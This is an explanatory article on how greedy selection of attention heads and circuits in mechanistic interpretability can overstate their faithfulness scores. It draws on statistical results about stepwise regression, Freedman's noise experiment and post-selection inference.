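# Selection bias when a few components are chosen to explain a neural network

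## How a few parts of a network are chosen to explain it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Typically, a researcher names a few parts out of hundreds or thousands and argues that they carry out some behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right person's name. The researcher usually finds these parts by trying many, keeping the ones that help most, and reporting how well those do. Statisticians know that this sort of search inflates the coefficients of the variables it picks in regression. It may also make the chosen parts of a network look better than they are.

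### Components

Most of this work is on transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Each layer updates these numbers. At the end, the network gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and a higher logit means the token is more likely.

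A component is any part of the network that a researcher can switch off or replace on its own. Attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another's, are a popular choice. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that much of the field still uses, has 144 of them, 12 in each of its 12 layers. A neuron is a smaller component, a single number in the network's activations. One neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, so some researchers prefer features. A feature is a direction in the activations found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to reconstruct the activations as a sum of a few active units out of thousands. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with 64 features for every dimension of the original activations. The reconstructions missed between 1 and 15% of the variance, and the researchers kept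 the missing part in their circuits as extra components.

Connections between parts also count as components, and they far outnumber the parts. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) counted 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small. A circuit is a set of components, with or without the connections between them, that supposedly carries out a behaviour.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes what is probably the best-known circuit, found in GPT-2 small. The researchers gave the model unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is Mary. They measured the behaviour by subtracting the logit of the other name from the logit of the correct name, and the difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples. They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some of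 these detect that a name has occurred twice, some suppress the repeated name, and "Name Mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

### Switching components off

To find out what a component does, researchers remove its contribution, which is called ablation, and see what changes. The crudest method sets the component's activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later layers depend on the average activation as a sort of constant, so they replaced activations with averages. They averaged over similar sentences with three unrelated names, so an ablated head still conveys that a name belongs in a given position, but not which name. Researchers can also replace a component's activation with its activation on another prompt.

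Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one component's activation replaced by the saved one, and checks how far the answer has moved from Rome towards Paris. The researcher repeats this for every component of interest. Since both prompts are English sentences about where a landmark is, the method will detect only components that deal with *which* landmark it is. A component that handles the language of the sentence will appear to have no effect, even if the model needs it.

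### The faithfulness score

For a whole set of components, researchers turn the experiment around: they ablate everything outside the set and ask how much of the behaviour is left. The faithfulness score puts the answer on a scale. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, define it for a set C in a network N as

$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

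Here m is the measure of the behaviour, such as the average logit difference. m(N) is its value in the intact network, m(C) is its value when only C works normally, and m(∅) is its value with every component ablated. A score of 0 means C recovers none of the behaviour, and 1 means it matches the intact network.

Suppose the difference between a network's outputs for the right and wrong names is 3.5 when the network is intact, 0.5 when everything is ablated, and 2.9 when five heads are kept and the other 139 are ablated. The five heads then score (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8.

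The score can exceed 1, because GPT-2 small has heads that work against the right answer, and a circuit that leaves them out can do better than the full network. Hanna and colleagues set the zero point at the network's performance on corrupted prompts, in which the clue to the answer has changed. In their test of gender bias (does "The nurse said that" lead to "she"?), GPT-2 small had a logit difference of 0.88 on the normal prompts and −3.22 on the corrupted ones. A circuit with no preference between the pronouns would have a difference of 0, and would therefore score 3.22 / 4.10, or about 0.79. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found more generally that small, reasonable-looking changes to the ablation method often shift the score a lot, so a score means little without a description of how it was computed.

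A set that scores near 1 is *sufficient*: it reproduces the behaviour when everything else is ablated. A set is *necessary* if ablating it from the otherwise intact network destroys the behaviour, which means that everything outside the set scores near 0. In the example, suppose that ablating only the five heads leaves a difference of 2.6. The other 139 heads then score 0.7. The five heads can produce most of the behaviour alone, but they are not necessary, because the network still produces most of it without them.

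Heimersheim and Nanda use logic gates to explain how a component can be necessary for a behaviour but not sufficient, or sufficient but not necessary. The first happens when the behaviour needs both A and B, and the second when either one is enough. Wang and colleagues found the second case in GPT-2 small. When they knocked out all the Name Mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over the copying.

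### The search

How does one arrive at five heads, or 26? Trying every set is hopeless, since there are about 770 trillion ways to choose 10 heads from 144. Greedy forward selection is the obvious shortcut:

1. Start with the empty set S, so that every component is ablated. Fix a threshold, say 0.85.
2. For each component outside S, compute the score of S with that component added, averaged over the prompts at hand.
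3. Add to S the component that gave the highest score.
4. Stop if S now reaches the threshold. Otherwise go back to step 2.

Some versions stop at a fixed size, or when the best remaining component adds less than a set amount. The performance threshold is a convention. Hanna and colleagues aimed for 85% of the model's performance, and *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) used the same target for protein models. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) used 90%. Reaching that level on a copying task took 61 attention heads in ordinary GPT-2 and 9 in a version with sparser attention.

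Step 2 compares 144 heads for the first pick, 143 for the second, and so on down to 135 for the tenth. That makes 144 + 143 + … + 135 = 1,395 scores, each averaged over the whole list of prompts. The search keeps the highest-scoring head from each round. A head can score highest because it has a large effect, or because these particular prompts happened to suit it.

*Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020) describes the same procedure for single neurons, except that the score is how well a small classifier, or probe, can predict a grammatical property from the chosen neurons. Picking 50 neurons out of 768 this way would require training more than 37,000 probes. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) instead uses one probe that works for any combination of neurons, which avoids the repeated training but leaves the number of comparisons the same.

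For heads, *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) reports a single round of the search. The search started with a circuit that scored 78.4%, added each left-out head in turn, and found seven that changed the score by more than 1.5%. Adding the six helpful heads raised the circuit's score to 89%, and adding the harmful seventh as well lowered it to 82%.

### Its relatives

Backward elimination starts with the intact network and removes the parts that don't seem to matter. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automated this for connections with an algorithm named ACDC, which starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each connection, ACDC substitutes the value from a corrupted prompt and measures how much further the network's predictions move from the original ones. If the extra movement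 is below a threshold, ACDC removes the connection permanently. On a task where GPT-2 small must continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections.

ACDC tests each connection against the threshold once, in sequence, and never compares all the connections with each other. The result can therefore depend on the order of testing, and Conmy and colleagues found one such case. ACDC also needs fewer evaluations per component than a full greedy search. According to Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, one pass takes about one evaluation per component. Repeating the pass over the remaining components until no single one can be removed takes on the order of the square of the number of components. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) applies backward elimination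 to whole heads, greedily switching them off until a set number have been removed.

Other methods score every component once and keep the highest-scoring ones. The scores can come from real interventions. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) ranked the 144 heads of GPT-2 small by their individual effects and added them in that order. The top two heads recovered 72.8% of the loss (the model's prediction error), and the top eight recovered 98.0%.

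More often the scores come from gradients, because gradients take little compute. A gradient measures how fast the output changes with a small change in an activation. Multiplying it by the difference between a component's normal and corrupted activations estimates the effect of ablation. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every connection at once. The estimate is wrong where the output barely responds to a small change but responds strongly to a large one. To fix this, Hanna and colleagues proposed EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted prompt and the normal one, five in their experiments.

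Confusingly, Hanna and colleagues then build the circuit with what they call a greedy algorithm, although the scores stay fixed throughout. It starts from the output and repeatedly adds the connection with the largest absolute score that attaches to the circuit so far. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) also describes a greedy search, which ranks the heads once, then goes down the list and keeps those that improve the circuit so far. Standard greedy forward selection recomputes every candidate's score at every step. It can therefore find a head that helps only in combination with others, but it requires many more comparisons.

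EAP-IG is still a standard baseline, for instance in *Beyond Patching* (2026), which ranks all 144 heads of GPT-2 small once per method. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) scores many whole sets of heads, large ones first and then smaller ones, instead of judging heads one at a time. Its algorithm learns from these scores how likely each head is to belong in the chosen set. The search still compares candidates on a sample of prompts.

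### Which prompts the score comes from

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats explaining a network as a statistical problem. Researchers want to know a component's expected effect over all prompts of a certain kind, but they estimate it from a finite list. The *selection sample* is the set of prompts on which the search compares components, and a *fresh sample* is a set of prompts that played no part in the search. Selection bias is the difference between the chosen components' score on the selection sample and their expected score on fresh prompts of the same kind. If ten heads score 0.88 on the prompts used to pick them and would average 0.81 on fresh ones, the bias is 0.07.

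Some researchers choose components on one sample and score them on another. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) describes finding a circuit on one split of the data and scoring it, unchanged, on another. MIB provides a training split for finding circuits, a validation split for tuning, and two test sets, one of which entrants never see. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a competition using the same benchmark, lists 10,000 training prompts for the Mary-and-John task but only 110 for multiple-choice questions about colours. The hidden Mary-and-John prompts contain names and objects that the public ones lack. This makes the test harder, but a lower score on it could come from the new words as well as from selection.

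A second experiment on the prompts used in the search is not a fresh test of the chosen components. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which tries components one at a time to get ideas, from confirmatory patching, which ablates many at once to check a proposed circuit. They advise using a wide range of prompts for confirmatory patching, which is sensible, but a wide range can still include the prompts used in the search.

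### What "these components matter" can mean

If a search returns ten heads and a researcher writes that they matter for the behaviour, this may mean that the set scores well on new prompts. The researcher can check this by keeping the ten heads fixed and computing their faithfulness on a fresh sample.

Saying that a set of components explains a behaviour may mean that the set beats others of its size. A score of 0.8 for ten chosen heads is less impressive if ten random heads score 0.75. The check is to compare the chosen set with random sets of the same size, often drawn from the same layers. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) shows why this is worth doing. It studies a Qwen language model that picks up a labelling rule from examples in its prompt. With the late layers of neurons left working, keeping the 67 named heads did no better than keeping 67 random heads or none at all. With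 12 more heads, the circuit kept about 60% of the behaviour. With 189 heads, it outperformed the intact model, while a random set fell far short.

Saying that ten heads explain a behaviour may also mean that the network relies on them, so that ablating only those heads destroys the behaviour. Marks and colleagues ran this check on held-out prompts about subject-verb agreement. Ablating only a few features from their circuits destroyed the model's performance, whereas it took hundreds of neurons to do the same. The Name Movers in GPT-2 small would fail this check, even though they copy the name in the intact network.

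## What greedy selection does to a regression

Linear regression predicts an outcome y from a weighted sum of other variables, the predictors:

$$y=b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_kx_k+\text{noise}$$

The coefficient b₁ is the change in y when x₁ goes up by one unit and the other predictors stay the same. Researchers estimate b₁ from a sample, so the estimate will differ from the true value, and the standard error is the typical size of that difference. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives the t-value. If the true coefficient is zero, the t-value is outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time, so by convention researchers call a t-value outside that range "significant". They also report R², the share of the variance in y that the predictors account for.

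All of this assumes that the researcher chose the predictors before looking at the data. In practice there may be dozens of candidates and little theory to choose between them. Carnegie Mellon's *lecture 27* describes one way to choose, forward stepwise regression, "also known as greedy regression". Researchers use the same greedy forward selection on attention heads, but they add components instead of predictors and judge the result by a faithfulness score instead of the fit of the regression.

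### Why a selected coefficient is too large

If a single predictor has true coefficient b and standard error s, its estimates over many samples form a bell curve centred on b, so they are right on average. But if the researcher keeps the predictor only when its estimate exceeds a cutoff c, the estimates below c are never reported, and the average of the rest must be higher than b.

To find out how much higher, write the estimate as b + sZ, where Z is a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Let φ be the height of the standard normal curve and Φ the probability of falling below a given point. The estimate exceeds c whenever Z exceeds a = (c − b)/s. The average of Z over those cases is

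$$E[Z\mid Z>a]=\frac{\int_a^\infty z\,\varphi(z)\,dz}{1-\Phi(a)}=\frac{\varphi(a)}{1-\Phi(a)}$$

The integral is easy because the derivative of φ(z) is −zφ(z). The expected value of a reported estimate is therefore

$$E[\text{estimate}\mid\text{kept}]=b+s\,\frac{\varphi\!\left(\frac{c-b}{s}\right)}{1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{c-b}{s}\right)}$$

Suppose b = 1, s = 1 and c = 1.96. Then a = 0.96, φ(0.96) is about 0.252 and 1 − Φ(0.96) is about 0.169, so the researcher will keep this predictor in about 17% of samples. The estimates reported from those samples will average 1 + 0.252/0.169, or about 2.5, although the true effect is 1. An accurate estimate of 1 would have failed the cutoff, so a more careful calculation would not help.

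Selection barely biases the estimates of large effects. With the same cutoff and standard error, a true coefficient of 3 is estimated at 3.27 on average, and a true coefficient of 5 at 5.00. The bias is larger for effects near or below the cutoff.

Lukacs, Burnham and Anderson (2010), in *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox*, measured the inflation in a simulation. They ran stepwise selection on 1,000 datasets of 40 observations, with one weak predictor (true coefficient 0.05) and seven useless ones. When the weak predictor was selected, its coefficient averaged 0.168, more than three times its true value. A two-sided version of the formula gives 0.17, using a standard error of about 0.158 and a cutoff of about 1.44 standard errors in either direction, which comes from the selection rule (a p-value of at most 0.15). The formula also implies that nearly a quarter of the selected estimates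 have the wrong sign.

### The best of many candidates

In forward stepwise regression, a predictor also has to beat all the others, which amounts to a cutoff determined by the data. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) analyses this for a randomised trial in which a researcher reports the effect of whichever treatment did best. Given the runner-up's estimate, the winner's estimate follows a normal distribution cut off below at the runner-up's. The formula above therefore still applies, with the runner-up's estimate as c.

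The inflation grows with the number of candidates. If ten candidates all have the same true effect and their estimates are independent, the highest estimate will overshoot by about 1.5 standard errors on average, and with 50 candidates by about 2.2. Andrews and colleagues found that ordinary 95% confidence intervals for the winner were reasonable with two candidates but could contain the true value far less than 95% of the time with ten or fifty. When they reanalysed an experiment on matching donations to charity, their corrected estimates for the best-performing treatment fell below the conventional confidence interval. If one candidate is much better than the rest, though, it wins in nearly every sample and there is almost no bias to correct.

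Testing many candidates also makes it likely that a useless predictor will look significant. A useless predictor has a 95% chance of failing a significance test at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance that all 50 useless predictors fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so there is a 92% chance that at least one passes. On average, 2.5 will pass. A greedy search picks the strongest-looking of the 50 first, so its first pick will usually be a useless predictor that passed the test.

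### Freedman's experiment on pure noise

The best-known demonstration is in a 1983 paper on screening regression equations by the statistician David Freedman. Freedman filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers, then took one column as the outcome and the other 50 as predictors, so no predictor was related to the outcome. He fitted a regression with all 50, kept only the predictors that were significant at the lenient 25% level, and fitted a second regression with those to the same data. This procedure is cruder than a greedy search, but it shares the flaw of using the same data to choose the predictors and to evaluate them.

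Freedman repeated the simulation only ten times. Alexej (2017), in *Freedman's paradox*, reran it 1,000 times with the same dimensions and the same 25% rule, and got these averages:

| | All 50 predictors | After screening |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| F-statistic | 1.05 | 3.28 |
| p-value of the F-test | 0.50 | 0.011 |

An R² of 0.50 from pure noise may look alarming, but it is what one should expect. Each useless predictor soaks up about 1/n of the variance in a sample of n observations, so 50 of them soak up about half the variance of 100. The F-test takes this into account. With no intercept in the regression, as in Alexej's version, it computes

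$$F=\frac{R^2/k}{(1-R^2)/(n-k)}$$

where k is the number of predictors. For the full regression this is (0.50/50)/(0.50/50) = 1, which is the value for predictors that explain nothing beyond chance. The average p-value of 0.50 is also correct for noise.

The error arises in the second regression. About a quarter of the useless predictors pass the screen, so k is about 12.5. If a researcher had picked 12 or 13 predictors without looking at the data, they would have an R² of about 0.125 and an F of about 1. The predictors that passed have an R² of 0.31 because they happened to match the noise. This gives an F of about (0.31/12.5)/(0.69/87.5) = 3.1, close to the simulated average. The table that turns F into a p-value applies to predictors picked without looking at the data. The calculation also leaves out the other 37 or so predictors, although the researcher tested them too.

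Forward selection itself produces the same result. The University of Wisconsin's *Example* (2015), a teaching page on data snooping, applies stepwise regression to 100 observations and 50 noise predictors. The procedure keeps six predictors, and the fitted model has an R² of 22.9% and an F of 4.61. For six predictors chosen in advance, an F that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand samples.

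Stepwise selection can also make the coefficients of useless predictors look significant. In their main simulation, Lukacs and colleagues used 40 observations of 20 useless predictors and ran stepwise selection 10,000 times, with the default settings of a popular statistics package (enter at a p-value of 0.15, remove above it). The 95% confidence intervals for the selected predictors contained the true value of zero only 41.9% of the time, so about 58% of these predictors looked significant at the 5% level. Tightening the entry threshold to 0.05 lets in fewer useless predictors, but every one that gets in has an interval that excludes zero, so coverage drops to 0%.

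Lukacs and colleagues admit that pure noise is an extreme case, because researchers normally have some reason to think that a few of their predictors matter. The problem remains when some of the predictors are real. Flack and Chang (1987), in *Frequency of Selecting Noise Variables in Subset Regression Analysis*, simulated that situation and found that in most samples a large percentage of the selected variables was noise, especially with many candidates relative to the number of observations. The adjusted R² was also highly inflated, because the usual adjustment counts only the predictors in the final model. Applied to Alexej's averages, it would lower the R² from 0.31 to about 0.21, while the true value is zero.

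How much harm greedy selection does depends a lot on the setting. In one simulated dataset on freerangestats.info (2024), stepwise selection raised the false positive rate only from 6% to 8%. Further simulations on the site showed more problems with small samples, correlated predictors and weak signals.

### Why the standard errors are too small

The standard error of a coefficient depends on how much variance the regression leaves unexplained. A search keeps the predictors that happened to fit the noise, so the leftover variance is too low. In Alexej's rerun, the screened regressions left 69% of the variance unexplained. Dividing by 87.5 remaining degrees of freedom gives an estimated noise variance of about 0.79, when the true value is 1, so the standard errors are about 11% too small. Freedman, Pee and Midthune (1992) studied this effect in *The problem of underestimating the residual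 error variance in forward stepwise regression* (L. S. Freedman is not the Freedman of the noise experiment). They concluded that it becomes a practical concern when there is more than one variable for every four observations, and is more serious for logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes.

But an 11% error would lower the coverage of a 95% interval only to about 92%, so it can't account for the 42%. Much of the remaining shortfall comes from the inflation itself, which centres the interval in the wrong place.

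The usual formula for the standard error also leaves out uncertainty about which model will be selected. It describes how much an estimate would vary if the researcher fitted the *same* model to sample after sample, but a researcher who repeated the whole analysis would often end up with a different model. Berk, Brown and Zhao (2010), in *Statistical Inference After Model Selection*, illustrate this with two models of the same data. Under the first, the estimates of a coefficient average 12 with a standard deviation of 2. Under the second, they average 4 with a standard deviation of 1. If the selection procedure picks the first model 20% of the time and the second 80% of the time, the combined estimates average 5.6, which is wrong whichever model is correct. Their standard deviation is 3.4, larger than under either model, and their distribution has two peaks. Yet a researcher who ends up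 with the second model will report a standard error of about 1.

### Correlated predictors

Two models' estimates of a predictor's effect can differ this much only if that predictor is correlated with the others. Dropping a predictor changes the remaining coefficients only when the predictors are correlated, because one that stays in the model then takes over part of the dropped one's effect.

Berk and colleagues simulated this using three predictors, W, X and Z, with true coefficients of 0, 1 and 2 and correlations between 0.73 and 0.85. They drew 10,000 samples of 200 observations and ran forward stepwise regression on each, using AIC, a common criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra predictors. The procedure selected the correct pair, X and Z, in 66% of samples, Z alone in 17% and all three predictors in 11%. In the other 6%, it included W and left out either X or Z.

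When the model includes both real predictors, X and Z, the coefficient of Z is 2. Without X, it becomes 2 + 1 × 5/7, or about 2.7, because the covariance of X and Z is 5 and the variance of Z is 7. The distribution of t-values for Z therefore had two humps. Their standard deviation was 2.3 across the chosen models, compared with 1.0 when the right model was known in advance.

Selection inflated the t-value of X, which averaged 2.2 with the right model fixed in advance and 2.6 when the search had selected X. AIC keeps a predictor when its t-value is beyond about 1.41, and the truncated-normal formula with b = 2.2, s = 1 and c = 1.41 gives an average of 2.57. The spread of the t-values for X shrank from 1.0 to 0.79 because selection had cut off the lower end. So selection doesn't always make estimates more variable, and a researcher could be misled even with a standard error that was too large.

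Selection distorts significance tests even when the search finds the right model. In the samples where the search chose exactly X and Z, the coefficient of X was significant 76% of the time, compared with 60% for a researcher who knew the right model from the start. The rate is 16 points higher because it leaves out the samples in which X's effect looked weak. Z, which has a much stronger effect, was significant about 99% of the time either way.

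Greedy selection is not really the cause of these distortions. Berk and colleagues repeated the exercise with a search through all eight possible models, which can't miss a good combination because of a bad first step. It found the right pair 64% of the time, and the distortions were about the same.

Correlation makes the choice unstable because correlated predictors are hard to tell apart. If two predictors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard errors of their coefficients are 1/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 2.3, times as large as they would be without the correlation. Making up for this takes about five times as many observations. Either predictor can also substitute for the other, so small random variations in the sample determine which one enters first. The other then adds little to the fit and may never be selected.

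Derksen and Keselman (1992) simulated forward selection, backward elimination and a stepwise combination of the two. The correlation between predictors affected how often the real ones were selected, and the number of candidates affected how many noise variables were selected with them. Adjusting for the total number of candidates, instead of the number in the final model, gave a good estimate of the true R², which fits with what went wrong in Freedman's second regression. Sample size had little practical effect on the number of real predictors selected. This can't be true in general, because with enough data any real effect will clear a fixed cutoff. It probably reflects the sample sizes and effects they simulated, but it does suggest that moderately more data may not help much.

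### Leeb and Pötscher's impossibility result

The formula for how selection distorts an estimate's distribution contains b, the true coefficient. Researchers therefore can't simply calculate the distortion and subtract it, because b is what they are trying to find.

Suppose a selected predictor has a t-value of 2.5 and the cutoff is 1.96. If the true coefficient is one standard error from zero, selected estimates overshoot it by 1.5 standard errors on average. If it is 2.5 standard errors from zero, they overshoot by about 0.5. A t-value of 2.5 is compatible with both. A larger sample would distinguish these two coefficients, but the same ambiguity would remain for smaller coefficients that are one and 2.5 of the new standard errors from zero.

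Hannes Leeb and Benedikt Pötscher prove a theorem about this in *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?* (2006). They consider a researcher who cares about some coefficients and uses the data to decide which other predictors to include. For any fixed set of true coefficients, the researcher can estimate the distribution of the final estimates, given the selected model, with an error that goes to zero as the sample grows. But no method does this *uniformly*. At every sample size, however large, there are some true coefficients for which the estimated distribution has a substantial chance of being badly wrong, and the researcher can't rule out being in one of those cases.

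Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Can One Estimate The Unconditional Distribution of Post-Model-Selection Estimators?*, prove a similar result for the distribution over all the models that the search might have selected. Let G be the true distribution function (at a suitable point), Ĝ any consistent estimate of it from n observations, and θ the true coefficients. Consistent means that the error goes to zero for each fixed θ. Then for some constants R and δ,

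$$\sup_{\|\theta\|<R}P_{\theta}\left(|\hat G-G|>\delta\right)\to 1\quad\text{as } n\to\infty$$

As the sample size n grows, the probability of an error greater than δ goes to 0 for every fixed coefficient θ, but the worst-case probability over all θ within a distance R of zero goes to 1. Both hold because the worst-case θ changes with n. The coefficients that make large errors likely lie in a region that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as standard errors do.

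Resampling doesn't get around this. The bootstrap, a popular way to find out how much an estimate varies, redraws observations from the sample and repeats the analysis many times. Leeb and Pötscher show that their result covers every resampling method, including a bootstrap that repeats the search each time.

A better selection rule doesn't solve the problem either. Some rules are consistent, meaning that the probability of choosing the right model goes to 1 as the sample grows. Leeb and Pötscher (2005), in *Model Selection and Inference*, call it a myth that such a rule eventually lets one ignore the selection. The guarantee again holds for a fixed set of coefficients, and at any actual sample size there are coefficient values small enough for the rule to miss and large enough to affect the other estimates.

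The theorem is about estimating a distribution, which is demanding. It does not rule out confidence intervals wide enough to be valid in the worst case, or choosing the model on one sample and estimating it on another.

### What a larger sample fixes

Berk and colleagues go too far when they write that larger samples can't be expected to reduce the biases. The statement follows an example in which they fixed the chances of selecting two models at 20% and 80%, but in practice those chances change with the sample size. Later in the paper they say that with a very large sample and true coefficients far enough from zero, a search will choose the same model over and over, and the distortion disappears.

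The truncated-normal formula shows which parts of the problem go away. Take the predictor from before, with a true coefficient of 1, and suppose that its standard error is 1 in a sample of 100. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the sample halves them. The researcher keeps any predictor whose t-value passes the usual 5% test. Next to it, consider a useless predictor with the same standard error:

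| Observations | Chance of keeping the real predictor | Its average estimate when kept (truth: 1) | Chance of keeping the useless predictor | Average size of its estimate when kept (truth: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17% | 2.49 | 5% | 2.34 |
| 400 | 52% | 1.39 | 5% | 1.17 |
| 1,600 | 98% | 1.01 | 5% | 0.58 |

With 1,600 observations, the inflation of the real effect is negligible. The useless predictor's coefficient also shrinks, so it will do less harm to predictions. But the chance of selecting it stays at 5%, and its t-value when selected still averages 2.34 in absolute value, so it looks just as significant as before. Fifty useless predictors will still produce 2.5 false discoveries on average. To get rid of them, the researcher has to use a stricter cutoff, which misses more of the weak effects.

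The same split appears in Freedman's experiment. With 50 noise predictors and 10,000 observations instead of 100, the full regression would have an R² of only about 0.005, so it would appear to explain very little. The F-test after screening would still usually be falsely significant. F is roughly the average of the squared t-values, and predictors that pass a 25% screen have squared t-values that average about 2.9, whatever the sample size. With a dozen predictors and unlimited data, any F above about 1.75 is significant at the 5% level. If researchers use their larger samples to test proportionally more predictors, the R² stays inflated too.

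Correlated predictors cause a problem separate from sampling error. In the simulation by Berk and colleagues, W has a true coefficient of zero in a model with X and Z. In a regression on its own, W would have a coefficient of 2.8, because it is correlated with both of the predictors that matter. A larger sample would only make the estimate of 2.8 more precise. Both coefficients are correct, but the zero reflects what W adds to X and Z, while the 2.8 reflects how well W stands in for them. If two predictors are identical, no amount of data can determine which one a greedy search should choose.

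## The view that the same bias affects chosen components

The truncated-normal formula can apply outside regression. It requires an estimate that varies from sample to sample and is kept only when it beats a cutoff. A greedy search over attention heads meets both conditions. On this view, the scores of chosen heads are too high for the same reason that selected regression coefficients are.

### From predictors to components

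Each part of a regression has a counterpart in a component search:

| Regression | Component search |
|---|---|
| Observation | Prompt |
| Predictor | Component |
| Coefficient | Gain in score when the component joins the set |
| R² | Faithfulness score of the set |
| Sampling error | Variation due to the choice of prompts |

A gain in score measures the effect of switching on one component while the components already chosen stay on and the rest stay ablated. The gain can change when another component is chosen, just as a regression coefficient can change when another predictor is added. When heads are redundant, the one chosen first will appear to have most of the effect, as with correlated predictors.

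In *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a review of their field, Maleki, Sen and ten other statisticians (2026) also liken the search for circuits to picking a few variables from a large pool. They suggest defining the "variance explained" by a circuit by analogy with R².

Adding a component can lower the faithfulness score, whereas adding a predictor can't lower R² in the sample used for fitting. A head with no effect on average is about as likely to look harmful as helpful on a given set of prompts, but the search keeps the heads that look helpful.

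### A network without noise

The analogy with regression is looser for noise. In regression data, two people with identical predictors can have different outcomes. A trained network is a fixed function, so running the same prompt twice with the same heads ablated gives the same score, unless the ablation draws its replacement activations at random. All other sampling error comes from the choice of prompts.

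Suppose a head raises the score by 0.6 on some prompts and lowers it by 0.4 on others. Its average effect over 100 prompts depends on how many of each kind the researcher happened to include. If the head instead raised the score by 0.1 on every prompt, a single prompt would measure the effect exactly and no search could exaggerate it. A head that does nothing on any prompt will always have a measured effect of zero, unlike Freedman's columns of random numbers, which all correlated slightly with the outcome by chance. The components that can mislead a search are those whose effects vary a lot between prompts but average out to very little.

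A component search also fits no weights, since each component is either left on or ablated. Least squares regression fits every coefficient to the sample, which is how 50 useless predictors reached an R² of 0.50 before any screening. If someone chooses a set of heads before seeing the prompts, the set's score on those prompts will be about right on average, so only the inflation due to selection carries over from regression to component searches.

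The size of that inflation depends on how much the effects vary between prompts, which depends partly on the formula for the score. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) compares two formulas. One divides the circuit's total effect over all prompts by the network's total effect. The other computes a ratio for each prompt and averages the ratios. A few prompts on which the intact network shows almost no effect can dominate this average, because dividing by a number near zero gives extreme values. A search that uses the average of ratios therefore chooses among noisier scores.

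### The best-looking of 144 heads

Suppose that all 144 heads in GPT-2 small have the same true effect b, and that their measured effects have independent normal errors with standard error s. Any of the 144 heads can come out on top, and a head with an error of z standard errors does so if the other 143 all have smaller errors. The expected value of the highest estimate is therefore

$$b+s\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\cdot 144\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{143}\,dz\;\approx\; b+2.63\,s$$

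The standard error is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a head's effect across prompts and n is the number of prompts. If σ is 0.5 on the faithfulness scale, 100 prompts give a standard error of 0.05, and the best-looking head's effect is overstated by 0.13. With 10,000 prompts, these fall to 0.005 and 0.013.

Researchers could make the bias negligible by using more prompts, but this can take a lot of computing time. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* reports that testing the connections from every head to a single target with 100 prompts typically takes two hours on one graphics card. At that rate, 10,000 prompts would take more than a week per target.

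The multiplier grows slowly with the number of candidates. For the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, it is about 4.1 instead of 2.63.

Choosing several heads increases the total overstatement. The ten highest of 144 equal heads are each overstated by about 1.9 standard errors. If their gains add up, the set is overstated by about 19 standard errors, which is more than 0.09 even with 10,000 prompts. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiments with several treatments, cites a similar finding from online testing that companies can overestimate the total impact when they add up the effects of only their significant experiments.

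These figures assume independent errors, which is unrealistic, because every head gets its score from the same prompts. If the prompts happen to be easy ones, all the scores may go up together. To allow for this, split each head's error into a part U that all heads share and a part V that is its own:

$$e_i=s\left(\sqrt{r}\,U+\sqrt{1-r}\,V_i\right)$$

U and the Vs are independent standard normal variables, so each error still has standard deviation s, and any two errors have correlation r. The shared part moves every head by the same amount. It can't affect which head wins, and its average is zero. The winner is the head with the largest V, so the expected overstatement is

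$$2.63\,s\,\sqrt{1-r}$$

With 100 prompts and σ = 0.5, a correlation of 0.5 between the candidates' errors reduces the overstatement from 0.13 to 0.09, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 0.04. High correlations are plausible because in each round of a greedy search, every candidate is the same set plus a different head. The shared error remains in the reported score and is as likely to lower it as to raise it, so correlation reduces the bias without making the score more precise.

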